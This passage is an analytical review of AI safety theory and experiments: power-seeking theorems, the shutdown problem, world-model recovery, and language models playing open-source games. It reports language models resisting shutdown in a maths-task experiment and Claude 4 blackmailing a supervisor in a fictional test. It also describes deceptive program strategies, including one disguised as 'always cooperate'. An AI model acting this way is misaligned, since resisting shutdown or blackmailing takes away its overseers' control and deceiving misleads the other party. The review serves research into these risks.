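Turner later criticized the work more harshly than Thorstad did. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he wrote that he had "misdirected thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems". He thought the mistake was to assume that reinforcement learning produces a system that tries to get reward. In the methods developers use, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. The trained system often earns reward, but it may have learned habits that earned reward in training without trying to get reward. If so, a theorem about policies that are optimal for some reward function may not describe the system, even if we know the reward function exactly.

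In the essay, Turner mainly criticises another counting argument, which is that training will probably produce an AI system that schemes against its developers because more of the possible systems scheme than don't. He quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who show that the same reasoning would rule out ordinary learning. In a small version of their example, there are 100 ways to add two single digits and 19 possible answers. A network trained on 80 of these sums could answer the other 20 in 19²⁰ ways, or about 4 × 10²⁵, and only one of those is completely right. If we counted them all equally, we would expect a trained network almost never to learn addition. But when researchers trained networks on a sample of four-digit sums, the networks did well on sums they hadn't seen. Training evidently favours some possibilities very strongly, so counting them all equally is a poor way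 to predict what it will produce. In a footnote, Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and cites his own two papers on power-seeking.

Some of the replies limit this criticism. One commenter pointed out that some programs, such as the Go program AlphaGo, do search directly for reward by examining possible sequences of moves. Turner answered that its successor, AlphaZero, was still extremely good without that search. Another commenter asked about training a system for a very long time on tasks that reward it for bringing about specific outcomes in many circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training a system to act as an agent may well work. His reassurance was about models that learn mostly by imitating text, with a little reinforcement learning afterwards. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they did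 in early 2024, so the theorems might fit future systems better than the ones Turner had in mind, though that would be because of how developers chose to train them.

Another researcher had already raised a similar objection in an online exchange with Turner about the theorems, telling him that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, because the optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computing power. Turner defended the theorems as a simplified first step. He later added a note saying that the critic had been right and that not listening had been a serious error that greatly reduced the impact of his work. He still thinks the theorems are interesting as descriptions of agents that plan towards goals of their own.

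### Theorems without optimal agents

Later theorems dropped the assumption of optimality. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli conceded that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal and considered many other ways of making decisions. Even an agent that always picks the worst outcome fits the pattern. In the example with two rooms, it chooses shutdown only when shutdown has the lowest reward, which again happens in two of the six arrangements. The argument had only ever needed a decision process that a change of rewards can redirect from one outcome to another.

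This version is a real improvement, and Turner thought it had some chance of applying to realistic training. But it is still a count of the possible settings of a process, and it doesn't establish which settings developers will use. The original paper had acknowledged that designers usually try to choose good rewards.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) instead considers the goals a system might have learned in training, and what they imply in a new situation where the system could be shut down. Any goal that makes shutdown the best choice can be turned into one that makes it a mistake, by swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state the system could keep returning to. Since there are many such states, each goal that favours shutdown yields many that don't.

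*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that this result replaces one idealization with another. The agent no longer has to be optimal for its training reward, but it does have to acquire some goal that fits its training. The paper also describes software from Gladstone AI that in 2022 measured power-seeking incentives in reinforcement learning on simple maps of squares called gridworlds. It leaves open whether today's leading AI systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Experiments will have to answer that, because the theorems assume something about what the system has learned.

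Turner has since added warnings to the original paper. A footnote in the version copied in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* says the paper assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals. This is sometimes roughly true, such as for a chess program rewarded only for winning, and sometimes false.

### Preferences about the off switch

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asked whether developers could build an agent that pursues its goals competently, shuts down when somebody presses a button, and doesn't try to influence whether anyone presses it. In 2024, Thornley published theorems suggesting that this is hard for any agent with fairly ordinary preferences.

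Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the first of them. An agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Let U be what the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P what it expects if somebody does. If the agent prefers U to P, then it also prefers

(1 − f)U + fP to (1 − g)U + gP

whenever the chance f is smaller than the chance g. So it will try to prevent the press. If it prefers P, it will try to bring the press about.

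For example, suppose U is worth 10 to the agent and P is worth 4, and the chance of a press is 50 percent if the agent does nothing. Doing nothing is then worth 7 on average. Reducing the chance to 10 percent would be worth 9.4, and raising it to 90 percent would be worth 4.6. The theorem requires only a preference one way or the other, not numerical values like these.

Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preferences between two options don't depend on what else is available, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. If it is indifferent between two outcomes, it doesn't mind probability shifting from one to the other. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It cares what happens after someone presses the button or doesn't, but not whether it interfered with the button.

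Thorstad thinks some natural solutions reject the last assumption, since an agent might object to interfering. He also distinguishes what an agent generally wants from what it wants after someone makes a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An agent could likewise obey without giving up its ordinary goals. But a dog that obeys every request it hears might still learn to eat where it can't hear him, and Thornley's problem includes agents that try to prevent the request.

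### From a theorem to a training method

The theorem is useful to developers because it rules out an obvious solution, which is to make an agent exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one. Any indifference of this kind disappears as soon as one side improves slightly. An agent that is indifferent when both runs collect 10 coins will prefer the long run if it offers 11, and then has a reason to protect itself from shutdown.

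Thornley therefore proposed agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths, even if one is made slightly better. They could still be useful, because they would prefer 11 coins to 10 in runs of the same length. Such agents violate a standard assumption of decision theory, that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Here a theorem about idealized agents suggested which property of real agents to change.

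Thornley and several colleagues turned the idea into a reward function in 2024. The agent plays the same small map several times, choosing a shorter or a longer run each time. Its reward depends on how many of the available coins it collects, but shrinks if it has already chosen that length earlier in the series. If each repetition multiplies the reward by 0.9, an agent that collects everything it can and picks the long run twice gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. If it instead picks a length at random each time, with equal odds, it gets 1.95 on average, because half the time it picks two different lengths and gets 2. The agent can't see what it did in earlier runs, so choosing at random is the best it can do.

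In gridworlds with coins and a button that delays shutdown, agents trained this way learned to collect coins effectively and to choose fairly evenly between lengths. Agents with an ordinary reward nearly always chose the same length. The researchers measured evenness with the formula −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability that the agent chooses each length. With two lengths, it gives 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and 0 if the agent always picks the same length.

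Each of these agents was only a table of probabilities for its possible moves on a tiny map. In April 2026, Cullen and colleagues published work extending the method to language models. A language model that learns to choose evenly between short and long tasks may not stay neutral in a situation unlike any in its training, where it has much more to gain by continuing. The theorem can't rule this out, because it shows what follows from preferences, not whether training will produce them.

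Thorstad objects instead that the technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" by making AI systems perform worse. For example, a hypothetical delivery robot that is neutral about how long it runs may not try to avoid a breakdown that would end its run early, so its owners would have to give it some other reason to be careful.

### Language models that kept working

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested directly whether language models resist shutdown, in an experiment that Thorstad describes in detail. Thirteen models worked through a list of mathematics problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models learned that running the command again would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

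The results depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. When the instructions also told the models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting entirely and o3 resisted only 2 percent of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72 percent of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when they explained that complying meant continuing to run the command. It also disappeared when the models learned that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system.

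That last result is hard to explain if the models were trying to survive. They seem mostly to have been trying to finish their task, and to have been unsure whether the task or the shutdown took priority. An agent like Thornley's could also behave this way if clearer instructions changed its preferences. Testing the theorem's assumptions would require measuring those preferences separately, for example by checking whether a model ranks outcomes consistently when the same choice is worded differently.

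Thorstad doesn't think these experiments provide strong evidence of catastrophic risk, since no model could do any real harm by continuing and most of the trouble came from a single model. He also discusses a better-known experiment in which Claude 4 read fictional emails and then blackmailed a supervisor who planned to shut it down. He accepts that some leading models may already resist shutdown in some situations, but more research would be needed to conclude that they would resist when continuing meant catastrophe. All of these models date from 2025.

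Researchers have since developed broader tests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) shows how to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, and *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures how prone language models are to behaviour such as seeking power as a means to other goals. Both cite Turner's and Thornley's theorems, so the people who run experiments know about the theorems, though a citation doesn't show that anybody needed a theorem to think of the experiment.

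### Recovering a model of the world from behaviour

The third result is about whether a capable agent needs a world model, an internal means of predicting what its actions will do. Some AI researchers think it does, and others have suggested that a large collection of learned reactions could be enough. The question matters for safety because people might be able to extract a world model and see what the agent expects to happen, including things it hasn't mentioned.

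*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, proves that an agent good enough at a wide range of long tasks must have learned a world model. The proof also gives a way to recover that model by observing which tasks the agent treats as achievable.

In a simplified example of the method, a lever turns on a lamp 30 percent of the time. The researcher doesn't know this number but suspects that the agent does, and offers it two goals for the next 100 pulls. It can press a red button and try to get the lamp at most 20 times, or press a blue button and try to get it more than 20 times. A competent agent presses the blue button. If the dividing line is 40, it presses the red one. By moving the line, the researcher finds that the agent switches at about 30, which means it has learned that the lamp comes on about 30 percent of the time. The researcher can discover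 this without the agent stating it and without looking inside the agent.

The estimate p̂ of the true probability p has a limited error:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the formula, n is the length of the goals and δ measures how far the agent can fall short. With a δ of 0.1, the agent achieves every goal with at least 90 percent of the best possible probability. For the lamp, the error is then at most about 0.07 with goals of length 100, and about 0.007 with goals of length 10,000. If the agent handles only goals of length 1, the formula gives no limit. Richens and colleagues showed separately that an agent interested only in immediate results doesn't need a world model.

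The researchers tried the method on agents trained in a small, randomly generated environment. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. It was fairly accurate even for agents that failed badly at some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. This is encouraging, because every real system fails at some goals. But the researchers had built the environment and knew it completely.

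The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed rules, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. None of that is true of a language model working for a company, which sees a small part of a changing world and can't undo an email. About eight months later, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extended the result to agents that don't see everything. The assumption about competence may be harder to relax. A model can be excellent at programming and never have learned to compare two odd goals about lamps, so its poor choices between them would reveal little about what it knows.

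An agent can also "contain" a world model in the theorem's sense without making any predictions. An agent that looked up the best action for every goal and situation in an enormous table would satisfy the theorem, and a researcher could recover the lamp's probability from its choices, but no part of the agent would be making a prediction about the lamp. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem supports the search for world models in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The information must be there in some form, since the agent's choices depend on it, but it may not be in a form that anyone can find or use.

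Experiments had already provided some evidence for a more useful form. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board. They found that its activations represented which squares each player held. The theorem came later and explains why representations like these should be common among capable agents, but researchers had started looking for them without it.

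*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to train language models to predict how an agent's surroundings will respond to its actions. The theorem doesn't quite support that step, because it implies that a sufficiently capable agent already has a world model, not that adding a separate one will make an agent more capable. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives other arguments, for example that predicting these responses accurately requires reasoning and knowledge, which agents need anyway. Experiments are needed to determine whether the training helps.

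### Language models that write programs for each other

The theorem that FairBot cooperates with FairBot is about programs that search for proofs. Language models don't decide that way, but they can write programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models play games in which each player submits a program, visible to the other players, instead of choosing a move. They tested how well models predict and classify the strategies of such programs, and studied what happened when two models played each other repeatedly and when strategies competed in a larger population.

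Some of the models' strategies were cooperative, some maximized the player's own payoff, and some were deceptive. The models also changed their programs over repeated games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner consider these games a good setting for studying how cooperation develops and for steering models towards it.

Deception has no obvious place in the theorem, because FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will, and a misleading comment in the opponent's code doesn't affect the proof. A language model that skims the code might be easier to fool. Its opponent could submit a program named "always cooperate" that defects in the last round, with the relevant line buried in a long function. A model that checked only the name and the first few lines would be fooled. A proof about FairBot can't show how often this would work, since that depends on the models and the length of the code.

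The experiments also involve a different kind of openness, since only the programs are visible and not the models that write them. If two companies' AI systems negotiated this way, neither could see the other's goals, only what it had committed to in code. This could make the theorem more relevant than it first appears, because the models wouldn't have to resemble FairBot themselves. They could write a program like FairBot and use it to negotiate. The mathematics would then apply to the programs, as long as they searched for proofs and had enough time to find them. A developer who wanted AI systems to cooperate could ask them to use such programs and check whether they do.

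### Where cheaper proofs would have mattered

| Result | Assumption that is doubtful for trained systems | Experiment | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking (2019) | The system's goal is its reward, and it is optimal | Measurements in gridworlds, 2022 | About 3 years |
| Shutdown (2024) | The system has stable, consistent preferences | Agents in gridworlds, 2024; language models, 2026 | Less than a year; about 2 years |
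| World models (2025) | The system is competent at every goal in a large family | Agents in a small environment, same paper | None |
| Programs that read each other (2014) | The players decide by searching for proofs | Language models that write programs, 2025 | About 11 years |

The experiments tested quite different things. The gridworld software measured a quantity like the one Turner and colleagues had defined, not whether a trained system seeks power. Thornley's group tested a training method that the theorem had suggested. Richens and colleagues ran the most direct check of the four, testing the theorem's procedure on agents that broke its assumptions.

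Most of the delay for the program games probably arose because, until a few years ago, no trained system could read an unfamiliar program and write a sensible reply. A prover would have made the FairBot results easier to prove, and might have brought the 2016 extension to limited resources sooner, but researchers would still have had no trained system to test them on.

Turner's case is a good example of how faster proofs can improve a research question. He spent many hours on proofs, and a prover might have saved him most of them. It might also have led him to the second paper much earlier, since he could have found that even the worst possible agent fits the pattern by varying the assumptions and trying again. He would then have known by, say, 2020 that optimality was not essential.

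But the mistake he regrets most was treating reward as the trained system's goal. The theorems are correct, so no failed proof would have exposed it. He could have found it by reading the equations that developers use to update their networks, or by taking the critic's objection more seriously. A prover might have given him more time to think and so helped him notice sooner, but he might equally have spent the same thousands of hours on twenty times as many theorems about reward. His later papers and essay don't show which is more likely, and it probably depends on the person.

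Thornley's first theorem follows fairly directly from its assumptions, so a prover would have saved little time on the proof, but it could have been more useful for checking the assumptions. A researcher could remove each of the six in turn and have the prover look for an agent that satisfies the other five and leaves the button alone. Each example would show a possible way to build an agent that accepts shutdown, and each failure to find one would suggest that the removed assumption isn't needed. This work is tedious for people and well suited to a machine. Somebody would still have to decide which of these agents a developer could plausibly train.

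AI provers would probably help most with the world-model theorem, because people can weaken its assumptions one at a time and each step is a definite piece of mathematics. They could ask how the error grows if the agent is competent at only 90 percent of the goals, or if the rules of the environment slowly change. The answers would help experimenters decide which agents to try the method on next. But to apply any of them to a particular language model, experimenters would first have to measure its competence across a large family of goals, and running a few thousand trials may cost more than the proof.
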